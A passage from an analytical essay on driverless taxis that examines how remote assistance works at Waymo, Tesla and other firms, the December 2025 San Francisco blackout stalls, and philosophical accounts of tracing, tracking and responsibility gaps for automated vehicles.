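A service can be fully automated even if remote staff occasionally give advice. It stops being fully automated whenever a remote person drives, and it was never fully automated if staff had to watch every car and step in.

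By this test the services differ. All of Tesla's robotaxis in California have a safety driver behind the wheel, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*, so they are not driverless. Tesla also runs driverless cars in Texas, but its remote staff may take the controls as a last resort. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide also use remote driving. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, which makes its service the clearest case of full automation.

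Even that case is disputed. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman objects that a worker who tells a car the colour of a traffic light has done part of the driving, whoever is officially "in charge" of it. He is right. The assistant who told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus had no active signals was doing the car's recognition for it. But the strength of the objection depends on how often cars need such answers. It is weaker for a car that needs one in a hundred trips, and so still drives itself almost all the time, than for a car that needs one at every junction.

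In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith thinks level 3 is arguably a better label than level 4 for a car that waits for advice by pausing in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. Level 3 fits awkwardly, because Waymo's assistants cannot take over the driving. But level 4 requires a car to reach a safe stop by itself, and a car that stays in the middle of a junction until a person answers has not done that.

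### How a vehicle gets help

The companies described their procedures in letters to the US senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, has the simplest rule. Its staff may only inform or advise, and a truck acts on a suggestion only when it can do so safely (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). If nobody responds, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

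Waymo's letter is more detailed. A request goes through these steps:

1. The driving system meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request, sometimes even though it could confidently proceed.
2. Software assigns the request to a free worker with a certificate for that type of question.
3. The car keeps operational control and goes on working at the problem. It resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers.
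4. If the worker does answer, she may confirm a fact, check whether the cabin is clean, or suggest a path round an obstacle.
5. The driving system follows, delays or rejects the suggestion. In one of Waymo's examples, a car put off taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.
6. The worker returns to a pool and waits for the next request, from whichever car sends one.

Waymo (2024) compared this to phoning a friend. On average the answer arrives within seconds.

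Other companies' staff have somewhat different powers. A Motional car stops and proposes a plan, which staff can approve or replace, for example with two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. One of the tools they use most lets them draw a line on the screen for the car to follow. May Mobility's workers can approve a manoeuvre outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour but, like Motional's, cannot steer or brake.

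Tesla's can. Tesla's letter explains that staff may nudge a car a short distance forwards or backwards, reboot its systems or change its destination. When everything else has failed, they may take direct control of a car moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph. (Waymo has a much weaker tool, with which a worker could prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. By February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.)

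By October 2026 Tesla had reported 36 robotaxi incidents, including five crashes that happened while a person was driving remotely, according to the Romanian site Playtech.ro's *Cinci accidente Tesla Robotaxi ridică întrebări despre cine conduce*. One car hit a metal fence at about 8 mph, and another hit a construction barrier at about 9 mph. In Houston a car that needed help getting out of a dead-end road hit a tree stump, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). In August one car touched a parked SUV and another hit a rubbish container, both at walking pace or less. None of the five crashes injured anyone.

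Like the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, these crashes show that operational control is not enough to make a car do what people want. They do not show that remote drivers are worse than the software, because Tesla does not publish how often remote drivers take over, and they do so only in awkward places where the software has already failed to proceed.

### What the companies disclosed, and what they withheld

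Senator Markey sent 14 questions to seven companies on 3 February 2026. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer revealed that some of the company's remote staff worked overseas, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). The office published the resulting report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), on 31 March. The table combines the report's figures with those in the letters.

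| Company | Where the remote staff work | One-way transmission delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad (medians) |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Nuro | United States | 200 |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 from vehicle to worker, 80 back |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
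| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. About half of its assistants work in two Philippine cities. They hold Philippine driving licences and train on the road rules of the places they serve, but they don't need an American licence. A team based entirely in the United States handles the hardest work, such as dealing with collisions and the police. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reports that the fleet had passed 3,800 by September, and still gives the number of assistants as 70.

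Markey's office treats the delays and the foreign licences as serious risks. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. For assistance, transmission is probably the least important delay. A car travelling at 30 mph covers about 3 metres in 250 milliseconds, and another 67 metres if a worker then needs five seconds to assess the scene and answer. No assistant could prevent a crash at that speed even with an instant connection, so the driving system has to avoid collisions alone.

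In his report, Markey asks whether the assistant who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus had an American licence or was looking at outdated images. That assistant was in Michigan, where the usual delay is the shorter of the two and the staff presumably have American licences. A bill in the House of Representatives would require remote staff for driverless trucks to work in the United States, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). Such a rule might make the staff easier to inspect, but a similar rule for taxis would not have stopped that car from passing the bus.

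More importantly, all seven companies refused to say how often their staff intervene. Waymo also withheld its staffing ratios, its internal procedures and any record of crashes to which assistance had contributed, arguing that competitors could exploit them. However, its letter gives both the number of assistants on duty and the size of the fleet, so anyone can work out a rough ratio. Motional said that remote staff had played no part in any crash or near miss. It also said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now, but these percentages don't show how often remote interactions happen.

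Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is uninformative because its cars resolve most of them before anyone answers. That is a fair reason not to judge a company by its number of requests, but it doesn't justify withholding the other figure Markey asked for, the proportion of contacts in which a person's input changed what the car was going to do. That figure would show how much of the driving still depends on people.

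### The San Francisco power cut

Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire on Saturday 20 December 2025 cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But in some cases the software sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car stood at the junction until someone replied.

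Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline. The first lights failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had little trouble. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual number and the answers slowed. At about 5.55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park its cars or send them back to their depots.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. The commission counts only stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo replied that some of these cars may not have needed help and that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car by hand in the rest, at most 63 cases.

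Meanwhile, the stalled cars blocked other vehicles. At a hearing in March 2026, a city supervisor pointed to video of fire engines and buses stuck behind them, according to Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, and one caller waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo at first declined to disclose the number of stalls but conceded a "small number of instances" in which its cars obstructed emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It apologised at the hearing. It also agreed with officials that firefighters and police should not have to move disabled cars so often, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

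Koopman told Fortune that this was a failure of operational management, not software. The evidence mostly supports him. The cars had a workable rule for dark traffic lights and had applied it thousands of times. They stalled because of a human check that Waymo had introduced out of caution when its fleet was much smaller. Smith points out that a badly managed queue can make such a shortage of workers worse. Some of the stalled cars were blocking others, so answering requests in the order they arrived could leave the car at the front of a jam waiting while a worker helped one stuck behind it.

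### An illustrative calculation

Each additional human-driven car brings another person to pay attention to it, but the number of remote staff stays the same when many automated cars need help at once. The following example uses Waymo's published figures of 3,000 vehicles and 70 assistants. The other numbers are invented because Waymo does not publish the real ones.

Suppose every vehicle is on the road, each sends one request an hour, and a worker takes 30 seconds to answer it. The fleet then sends 50 requests a minute, which keep 25 workers busy. With 70 workers on duty, there is almost no wait.

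Now suppose that the lights fail in one city, where 800 of the vehicles need an answer after every five minutes of driving.

| | Requests a minute if nobody had to wait | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 800 vehicles in the blackout | 160 | 80 |
| 2,200 vehicles elsewhere | 37 | 18 |
| Total | 197 | 98 |

If the vehicles elsewhere still get prompt answers, 52 workers remain for the blackout. They can give about 104 answers a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets one every 7.7 minutes. Each car drives for five of those minutes and stands still for the other 2.7, probably at a junction, even though the staff had nearly three times the capacity they normally needed.

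Adding 28 workers would remove the queue. Software that asked for help half as often during a blackout would also remove it, because only 58 workers would then be needed. Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that its cars send fewer requests about dark traffic lights, and a sudden rise in such requests triggers an alert. As a result, the cars should follow human reasons better, although people will check fewer of their decisions.

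Events other than power cuts can also stop many cars at once. Hively (2026) reports in *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* that at least 100 robotaxis stopped at the same time in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Vehicles that share software and a network can all need remote help in the same minute, so a company that staffs for the average hour will have too few people when demand is highest.

### Whether remote assistance supplies tracking

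Remote staff can make up for part of what a driverless car lacks, because they can notice when a situation calls for a different ranking of reasons from the one its engineers fixed. Calvert and colleagues give the example of a car that is stuck behind double-parked vehicles because it will not cross the solid centre line by itself. Staff in a traffic management centre, who understand what the line is for, look at the road, judge that crossing here does no harm, and permit the car to cross this once.

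This is tracking in the full Delft sense, because the car's behaviour responds to a reason that a person has just recognised. It works only if the software detects that it needs help, the worker gets the facts right, the answer arrives in time, and the car acts on it. Waymo's service has failed to meet three of these conditions: the software did not detect that it needed help in the school bus cases of autumn 2025, a worker got the facts wrong in Austin in January 2026, and answers came too late during the San Francisco power cut. Smith speculated that the cars in San Francisco might also have been rejecting good advice, though Waymo's later account suggests that the backlog of requests was the cause.

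The companies' main assurance is that the driving system will reject dangerous advice. Markey's office replies that the Austin car did not. This kind of failure can be expected more generally, because a system can check a suggested path against the obstacles it senses, as Waymo's did with the cyclist, but cannot check the answer to a factual question in the same way. It asks such questions when its own evidence is unclear, so the safeguard is weakest when the car most depends on the worker.

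A sensible design would treat remote workers' answers differently depending on what they permit. An instruction to wait is usually safe for a stationary car to obey, unless it has stopped somewhere dangerous, such as a railway crossing. Permission to pass a possible school bus is not safe in the same way, so a company could require two workers to agree on it independently. This would add a few seconds and double the demand for staff on those requests, but the extra staffing is manageable if the requests are rare and spread out.

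### Whether remote assistance supplies tracing

Tracing requires a person who understands the vehicle and answers for it, and Calvert and colleagues suggest that this could be an employee in a control centre. Waymo's training gives the idea some support, since its assistants attend lectures on what the driving system can do, practise on recordings of real events and retrain every six months. A rested specialist with that background may well understand the car better than its passenger.

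Changing Lanes goes further and compares the work to air traffic control, which overstates the assistants' role. Controllers follow their aircraft continuously, and pilots normally have to obey them. A Waymo assistant first sees a car when its question appears, gives advice that the car's software can reject, and moves on to another car seconds later. Waymo itself rejects the similar comparison with airline dispatchers, saying that its assistants do not monitor the vehicles.

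Working conditions make it even harder to regard a remote assistant as the person in control. Waymo measures its assistants on speed as well as accuracy. Seventy people working nonstop could give each of its 400,000 weekly rides at most 1 minute and 46 seconds. An assistant who makes a mistake immediately loses her certificate and has to retrain before she can return, although she did not choose the question, the camera view, the time pressure or the software that acts on her answer. Critics of automation call a worker in this position a moral crumple zone, because she absorbs the blame for a system she hardly controls.

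She can still be responsible. If she answered "No" without looking at the bus, she did something wrong, and a company is entitled to expect care. But she is responsible only for that answer. Nobody at her desk could have changed the rule that made cars wait at dark lights, called in more colleagues, or taken the fleet off the road.

Other people at Waymo could do all of that. Some had set the confirmation rule and kept it as the fleet grew, and others suspended the service at 5.55 pm, almost an hour after the requests began to pile up. Remote assistants put a human back in the loop for one question at a time, and can provide tracking when the question is good and there is time to answer it. To provide tracing as well, they would need the power to hold a car until they were satisfied and to report a recurring fault to someone obliged to act on it. Even if they had those powers, a company would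 still need managers who could stop the fleet.

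## Tracing the vehicle's behaviour to a person who understands it

A manager who can take a fleet off the road also has to recognise when she should. The fourth premise of the Delft argument, the tracing condition, is that some person can understand what a driverless vehicle can do and can answer for its effects. A company can fail this condition even if it employs many clever and conscientious people.

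### From the drunk driver to the designer

Philosophers of responsibility use the term "tracing" for cases like that of a drunk driver. By the time he crashes, he is too drunk to respond to reasons, so by the usual tests he is not responsible for what he does at that moment. But he was sober when he chose to drink, and he knew that he would drive and what might happen. His responsibility for the crash traces back to that choice. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

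In the drunk driver's case, tracing connects two moments in one person's life. When a driverless car crashes, tracing has to lead through the software that determined the car's actions to somebody who was never at the wheel. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe that person by adapting the ownership half of guidance control, which requires a person to see, on good evidence, that her decisions have effects for which others may judge her. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin, for example, owns the result because she knew the coin was random and cannot blame it.

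A system meets the Delft tracing condition if at least one human involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying it satisfies both of these requirements:

1. She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
2. She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to her morally because of those effects and her role.

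The same person has to satisfy both requirements at the same time, but need not be the person whose reasons the vehicle follows. A taxi may stop at a crossing for a legislator's reasons, while an engineer understands how well it does so.

The phrase "in a position to understand" covers an engineer who could have read the test reports but never did. That is reasonable when the aim is to assign blame, because people are often to blame for not knowing what they should have known. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing is meant to ensure that there are always people able and motivated to prevent harm, which is much more than finding someone to blame. An engineer who has not read the reports will not prevent any harm. Elsewhere in the paper they set a stricter standard, saying that a weapon may be out of control if its commander does not actually feel that its actions are his own.

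The definition also allows the person to come from the system's "design history". An engineer who fully understood the software but resigned last year therefore meets it, even though she can no longer stop a car. For a fleet on the road, the fourth premise should require someone who actually understands the current software, still works for the company, and has the power to change what the vehicles do.

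### The duty to check beforehand

Modern airliners carry collision avoidance systems that coordinate with nearby aircraft and make them swerve apart. Pilots normally defer to these systems but may override them, for example when the other pilot is obviously ignoring his own system. Van den Hoven argued in earlier work that a pilot should check in advance whether his equipment will let him do what he ought to do, or have someone check it for him. If he could have checked but didn't, and the system then prevents him from avoiding a collision, his responsibility traces back to the missed check.

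A pilot cannot check everything, because he relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics he has never met. Designers therefore have a matching duty not to make his checks impossible or unduly difficult. If the pilot did what he could and a hidden fault still caused him to fail, responsibility may lie with the people who built, inspected or maintained the system.

The passenger of a driverless taxi can check very little, so this duty falls mainly on the company that runs the fleet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. Adapted to a taxi company's safety chief, the questions become:

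- How well do the cars drive compared with human drivers, and who else will be on these streets?
- Can the cars obey the traffic law in this particular city?
- Will anything about the coming days, such as a storm or a parade, require closer supervision?
- Can she take the cars off the road at once if conditions change?
- Could an outsider tamper with the software?
- How well trained are the remote staff?

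A check of this kind could have caught the problem Waymo had during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Anyone at the company who asked what would happen if a third of the city lost power could have worked out that the remote assistants would answer too slowly.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that generals could answer all of Saxon's questions merely because official procedures required them to. The same doubt applies to a safety chief unless her engineers give her test results she can use.

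### The evaluation cascade

Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe the evaluation cascade, a way of grading how well a system meets the tracing condition. They credit it to earlier work by Calvert and other members of the Delft team. An assessor scores each candidate from 0 to 5 on four aspects: operating the vehicle, being involved with it, understanding and being able to use it, and grasping one's own moral responsibility for it. The assessor keeps the highest score any candidate receives for each aspect, then works down the list, carrying forward the lowest of these scores so far.

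Their example is a car that either a person or the software can drive.

| Aspect | Highest score | Lowest so far |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | 5 | 5 |
| Human involvement | 4 | 4 |
| Knowledge of the system | 2 | 2 |
| Grasp of one's moral role | 2 | 2 |

The car's final score is 2 out of 5. Somebody or something was clearly driving it, and people were clearly involved, but none of those people understood the car or their own responsibility well.

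The 5 for operation is the driving system's score, although the rule as written covers only human scores. If only humans counted, every driverless taxi would get the lowest score for operation, and the cascade would carry that score through to the end. Under the theory, people can have control without operating anything, so the machine's score has to count, as it does in the example.

A more serious fault is that the cascade can combine high scores from two people when neither of them meets the definition. Suppose an engineer scores 5 for knowledge but 1 for moral role, because she thinks management is responsible for how the cars are used, while an executive scores 1 for knowledge and 5 for moral role. The cascade keeps both fives. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this kind of split as a responsibility gap.

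The repair is to score people before combining them. The assessor takes each person's lowest score and then picks the person for whom it is highest. If *s*(*p*, *a*) is the score of person *p* on aspect *a*, the two methods are:

- cascade: the minimum over *a* of the maximum over *p* of *s*(*p*, *a*)
- person by person: the maximum over *p* of the minimum over *a* of *s*(*p*, *a*)

The engineer and the executive then each get 1, so the company gets 1. For the same people and aspects, the cascade's result can never be lower than the person-by-person result, so its errors always make a system look better than it is.

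Real crashes have shown the same split. *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2020) examines three cars, each with a person behind the wheel: the Tesla in the fatal crash of 2016, an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, and a Tesla that hit a parked police car in California two months later. The Uber car's software detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact, and 1.3 seconds before impact it determined that the car had to brake. But Uber had disabled emergency braking, and the car was not designed to alert its operator, who was distracted and reacted only in the last second.

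Calvert and colleagues argue that in all three cases the drivers could be expected to know that people would hold them responsible, but probably did not appreciate the car's limits or their own slowness to react. The manufacturers understood the limits, as their warnings to drivers show, but many companies have used such warnings to avoid blame. The conclusion about the manufacturers is weaker than the one about the drivers, because a disclaimer shows what a company wants to avoid in court, but an engineer there may still feel fully responsible. The cascade could have given the cars in all three cases a respectable score.

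### Scoring a driverless taxi

Calvert and colleagues name the designer of the driving system as the person most likely to have meaningful human control at levels 4 and 5. Other people in a taxi company are also candidates. The scores below are invented to illustrate the method.

| | Involvement | Knowledge | Moral role | Lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning engineer | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
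| Safety chief | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Remote worker | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Passenger | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Highest score | 4 | 5 | 5 | |

The engineer knows the software best but considers its release someone else's decision. The safety chief decides where the fleet may drive and expects to be blamed if something goes wrong, but she relies on summaries of the engineers' tests. The remote worker understands the questions she receives but knows little about how the car will use her answers, and the passenger only chose the destination.

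Operation, which the driving system performs, scores 5, so the cascade runs 5, 4, 4, 4 and gives the taxi 4 out of 5. Scored person by person, the taxi gets 3, thanks to the safety chief. If she stopped reading the engineers' summaries and her knowledge fell to 0, the cascade would still give 4, but the person-by-person score would drop to 2. If her knowledge rose to 4 instead, only the person-by-person score would improve.

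Neither method considers whether the person has the power to act. A safety chief who needs the chief executive's permission to suspend a service may fully understand how the vehicles behave and still be unable to prevent the next crash. An assessor should therefore score a fifth aspect, how quickly the person can restrict or stop the fleet, and include it when looking for that person's lowest score.

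### Whether a supervising driver is the safer default

Research on drivers who supervise automated cars and take over when necessary suggests that they meet the tracing condition badly. Regulators who doubt that anyone at the company understands the vehicle could still require such a driver, because she would be easy to identify and would be there when something went wrong.

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, analysed 99 of 103 interviews with people who drove with Tesla's Autopilot or its Full Self-Driving Beta, both level 2 systems. They left out four interviews that were in German. Tesla had told these drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, stay alert, be ready to act immediately and accept responsibility, and the researchers used those instructions as their test of tracing.

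| Tesla's requirement | What drivers described | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel | Keeping both hands on it | 39 |
| | Keeping one hand on it | 13 |
| | Behaviour that depended on the system in use | 16 |
| Staying alert | Watching the surroundings | 17 |
| | Alertness on highways, often reduced | 7 |
| | Alertness that depended on the system in use | 26 |
| Readiness to act | Hands placed to correct the steering | 19 |
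| | Feet placed to use the pedals | 10 |
| | Readiness that depended on the system in use | 28 |
| Responsibility | Agreeing that it was theirs | 19 |

These figures count only drivers who mentioned something, so the 60 drivers outside the 39 may also have kept two hands on the wheel. The drivers who spoke about responsibility accepted it, and one expected that blaming Autopilot would fail in court. But drivers were less ready when they were more confident in the system. They were generally more watchful with Full Self-Driving Beta, which they trusted less, and more relaxed with Autopilot on the highway. One admitted to no longer paying full attention on familiar roads. Another rested both hands under the wheel and jiggled it whenever the car prompted.

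Suryana and colleagues conclude that the two systems do not fully satisfy meaningful human control. Their sample probably makes supervision look better than it is, because the participants came mainly from online groups of Tesla enthusiasts and Tesla had admitted people to the Beta partly based on their safety scores. The test of knowledge was also lenient, since a driver can keep both hands on the wheel without knowing what the car fails to detect. One participant did so "mostly so I don't get dinged". The interviews date from 2023 or earlier, and the software has improved since, but control may not have improved with it if better software makes drivers less watchful.

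The Delft simulator experiment with the undetected motorcyclist compared what supervising drivers did with how much control they felt they had. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* describes 24 drivers aged 23 to 36, all from the university, who wore virtual reality headsets and repeatedly overtook slower traffic at 50 km/h. Each driver made one run by hand and eight with automation. In four of the automated runs, the driver and the software turned the wheel together. In the other four, the software steered until the driver turned the wheel firmly enough to take over. Afterwards, the drivers rated from 1 to 10 how much they had felt in control, responsible, safe and understood by the car.

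The researchers had predicted 15 links between the drivers' behaviour and their ratings, but the data supported only one. The harder a driver and the software pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood her intentions. In every run the car was following a recorded path and could not understand what the driver intended. Neither the number of times drivers took over nor how far they departed from the car's path predicted how responsible they felt.

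The researchers expected quicker reactions to go with a stronger feeling of control, but found the opposite. They suggest that someone who reacts late has to make a larger correction, which may feel more like being in control. With 15 tests, a result of this strength (*p* = 0.014) could easily be chance, whereas the link with pushing against the software (*p* = 0.001) is harder to dismiss. Still, nothing in the experiment supports using a driver's sense of control as evidence that she has it. The participants also had an unusually easy task as supervisors, because the researchers had warned them that the automation might fail and it then failed in every run, whereas a real driver may go months between failures.

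Training could help if somebody were responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and colleagues held a discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who said that nobody is or feels responsible for making sure drivers understand the assistance systems in their cars. The examiners did not want monitoring to be part of driver training or a key task at the wheel. In *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025) report similar worries from a workshop of 11 experts, who said that some drivers do not know which mode their car is in.

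A supervising driver is therefore a poor default choice for this role. She usually accepts responsibility but often lacks the knowledge or readiness to act on it, and she tends to become less ready as the car drives better. Removing her does not guarantee that someone better suited will take her place, and none of these studies questioned the engineers or managers of a driverless fleet. But a company can train and test a few dozen employees far more thoroughly than a carmaker can train millions of customers.

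### Software that nobody understands

Even the best-trained employee cannot say what most of the learned parameters in a driving network do. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn threaten our ability to hold people responsible, because people are to blame for an outcome only if they could to some extent predict and control it. If no one understands the software, no one seems able to meet the tracing condition.

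The condition concerns what a system can do and what effects it may have, which a person can know without understanding every mechanism inside it. Anaesthetists still do not fully know how general anaesthetics produce unconsciousness, but they know which dose works, what can go wrong and what to watch for, and they are rightly held to account for their patients. Similarly, an engineer may know from thousands of tests how much room a car leaves for cyclists in the rain without knowing which parameters are responsible.

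This reply holds only for behaviour that the tests cover, and each new software release can make the tests outdated. The participants in Calvert and Zgonnikov's workshop therefore wanted regulators to certify software updates continuously, as well as the original vehicle.

Someone who understands a car in the required sense must therefore also know the limits of her knowledge. A company could test this by showing her scenes that are new to the current software, asking her what the car will do and how sure she is, and then running the scenes in simulation. If she is often confident and wrong, she does not understand the car. If nobody in the company can do better than guess how the car will behave on some kind of road, the fourth premise is false for that kind of road, and the operational design domain should exclude it.

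### Knowledge scattered through a company

Large companies divide the work on a driverless car among people who specialise in perception, planning, maps, remote assistance or a particular city. Waymo's first school bus failures show how an error can arise from the combined work of different specialists. The feature for making way and the later change in prediction may each have made sense to the people who wrote them, but apparently nobody foresaw how the two would interact. Some of the relevant information was outside the company, in recordings from the school district's cameras.

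Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that "human persons and institutions" should remain in control, but their tracing condition requires a person who understands the vehicle's behaviour. They are right to keep that requirement. One could reply that a company as a whole can understand what no employee does, since it can store far more information than anyone could remember and act on it through its procedures. But a company may have every relevant fact on file while each employee assumes that a colleague has dealt with it.

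A named officer is a better answer. She does not need to know every detail, as long as the engineers have to tell her the known limits of each release, she is competent to question them, and she can keep the cars off the road until she is satisfied. She would also need reports from outside the company, such as complaints from schools and fire departments. A company that operates in 15 cities might appoint an officer for each, but whoever approves a release for a city has to understand both the software and the streets, or the knowledge will still be split between people.

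Appointing an officer to answer for the cars is not enough, because a legal duty does not guarantee that she will feel their actions are her own. The experts at the workshop similarly distinguished nominal liability from real responsibility. An officer who has the title without the information or the authority is a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for failures she could not control. Before each release, the company could ask her which events would make her withdraw the cars, and then hold an unannounced drill to find out how long her order takes to reach them.

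## Who is morally responsible when nobody drives

Even if a driverless taxi company has an officer who knows the software, the streets and her own duties, one of its cars may kill somebody through no fault of hers. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether such deaths leave a responsibility gap, and whether such a gap matters.

### Matthias's argument

If you burn your house down with a candle, you are responsible, because everybody knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), uses this example to explain how responsibility normally passes from a machine's maker to its user. The operating manual tells the user how the machine will behave, so she can decide what to do with it, and she answers for the results as long as it behaves as specified. Matthias argues that learning machines upset this arrangement:

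1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose what to do in light of them.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its user can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Neither of them is therefore responsible for some of the harm it does, and nobody else is either.
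4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Therefore some harms will have nobody to blame.

Matthias describes a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It once leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which proves costly. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall in the long run, but could not have predicted this wait. Matthias adds that a machine that learns by trial and error must make errors, so its errors are not defects that a better programmer would have removed.

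Driverless taxis fit the second premise less well than the lift does. If an operator retrains the software centrally and tests each release, the rules the car follows do not change as it drives. But engineers still cannot predict every manoeuvre a large neural network will make, so a weaker version of the premise holds.

The first premise is harder to defend. A driver who speeds past a school cannot predict which child she will hit, if any, but people blame her because she could foresee that kind of accident. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, similarly points out that someone who chooses to use a dangerous device run by a randomising program is responsible for the harm it does, although she can neither predict nor control it. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, but he treats this as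 a separate point. That kind of responsibility is central in the case of a taxi company, because its managers control whether the cars go on the road. The argument therefore works only for harms of a kind that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

### Four kinds of gap

People want more than somebody to blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four forms of responsibility, each of which can be missing. The taxi examples here are invented.

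| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody whom others can fairly blame for a wrong | Two software changes interact and a taxi hits a cyclist, which none of the engineers could have predicted |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their part to those affected | The cyclist asks why the taxi pulled out, and neither the remote assistant nor the engineers can tell her |
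| Public accountability | Officials who can justify their decisions to a body with power over them | A legislature asks a regulator why he licensed the taxis, and he can only repeat the company's summary of its tests |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | A manager knows that the taxis pass cyclists closely but thinks her only job is to shorten waiting times |

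The first three concern what people owe after something has happened. The last, active responsibility, concerns what they should do beforehand, and it can fail in two ways. The manager in the table does not see that she has a duty. Another manager might see it but lack the training to act on it, or the strength to resist superiors who want the taxis on the road.

Learning software is only one cause of these gaps. Large bureaucracies produced them long before AI, because so many people contribute to a decision that none of them seems to have done enough to deserve blame. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Commercial secrecy is another cause. All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned refused to say how often their remote staff intervene, so an official who relied on their answers could not tell voters how much of the driving the software does.

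Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give practical reasons to care about culpability. People who can always excuse themselves have less incentive to prevent harm, victims may go without compensation, and angry people may look for a scapegoat.

### A death that the designers allowed for

The proposed solutions are easier to compare when applied to a single crash. The invented crash below adapts the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a careful driver who kills a child, which *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, 2014) also discusses.

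A driverless taxi is passing a row of parked cars at the legal limit of 20 mph. A child runs out five metres ahead. The software detects her at once and the taxi brakes hard after 0.3 seconds, but it needs nearly eight metres to stop. It hits her at about 15 mph, and she dies.

Everything worked as the designers intended. They had considered making the taxis pass parked cars at 10 mph, and at that speed this one would have stopped in under three metres. They decided against it, with the road authority's agreement, because slow taxis would hold up traffic and tempt drivers to overtake dangerously. Their tests indicated that even at 20 mph the taxis would hit far fewer children than human drivers do.

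Matthias's argument does not apply to this death, because the designers had both foresight and control. They knew that the taxis would occasionally kill someone in this way, and they chose the speed. But if their choice was reasonable, they do not deserve blame for it. In that case nobody is to blame for the child's death, and machine learning is not the reason.

### Sharing the risk among users

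Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin doubt that users of automated cars could be responsible for failing to intervene. German cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009, so the user of an even safer automated car would have to stay alert for a danger that almost never arises. They argue that the state would be defaming her if it condemned her for missing a danger she had no real chance to prevent.

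She did, however, choose a way of travelling that puts others at risk. So did every other user, and the one whose car hits somebody was just unlucky. Nagel holds that such luck matters morally only when the driver was at fault, for example by driving slightly too fast. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that no clear line separates the faultless driver from the slightly careless one, because anyone who drives knowingly takes some risk. They argue that it would be absurd if the smallest fault suddenly made luck enormously important. They conclude that users should share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance, which might depend partly on mileage.

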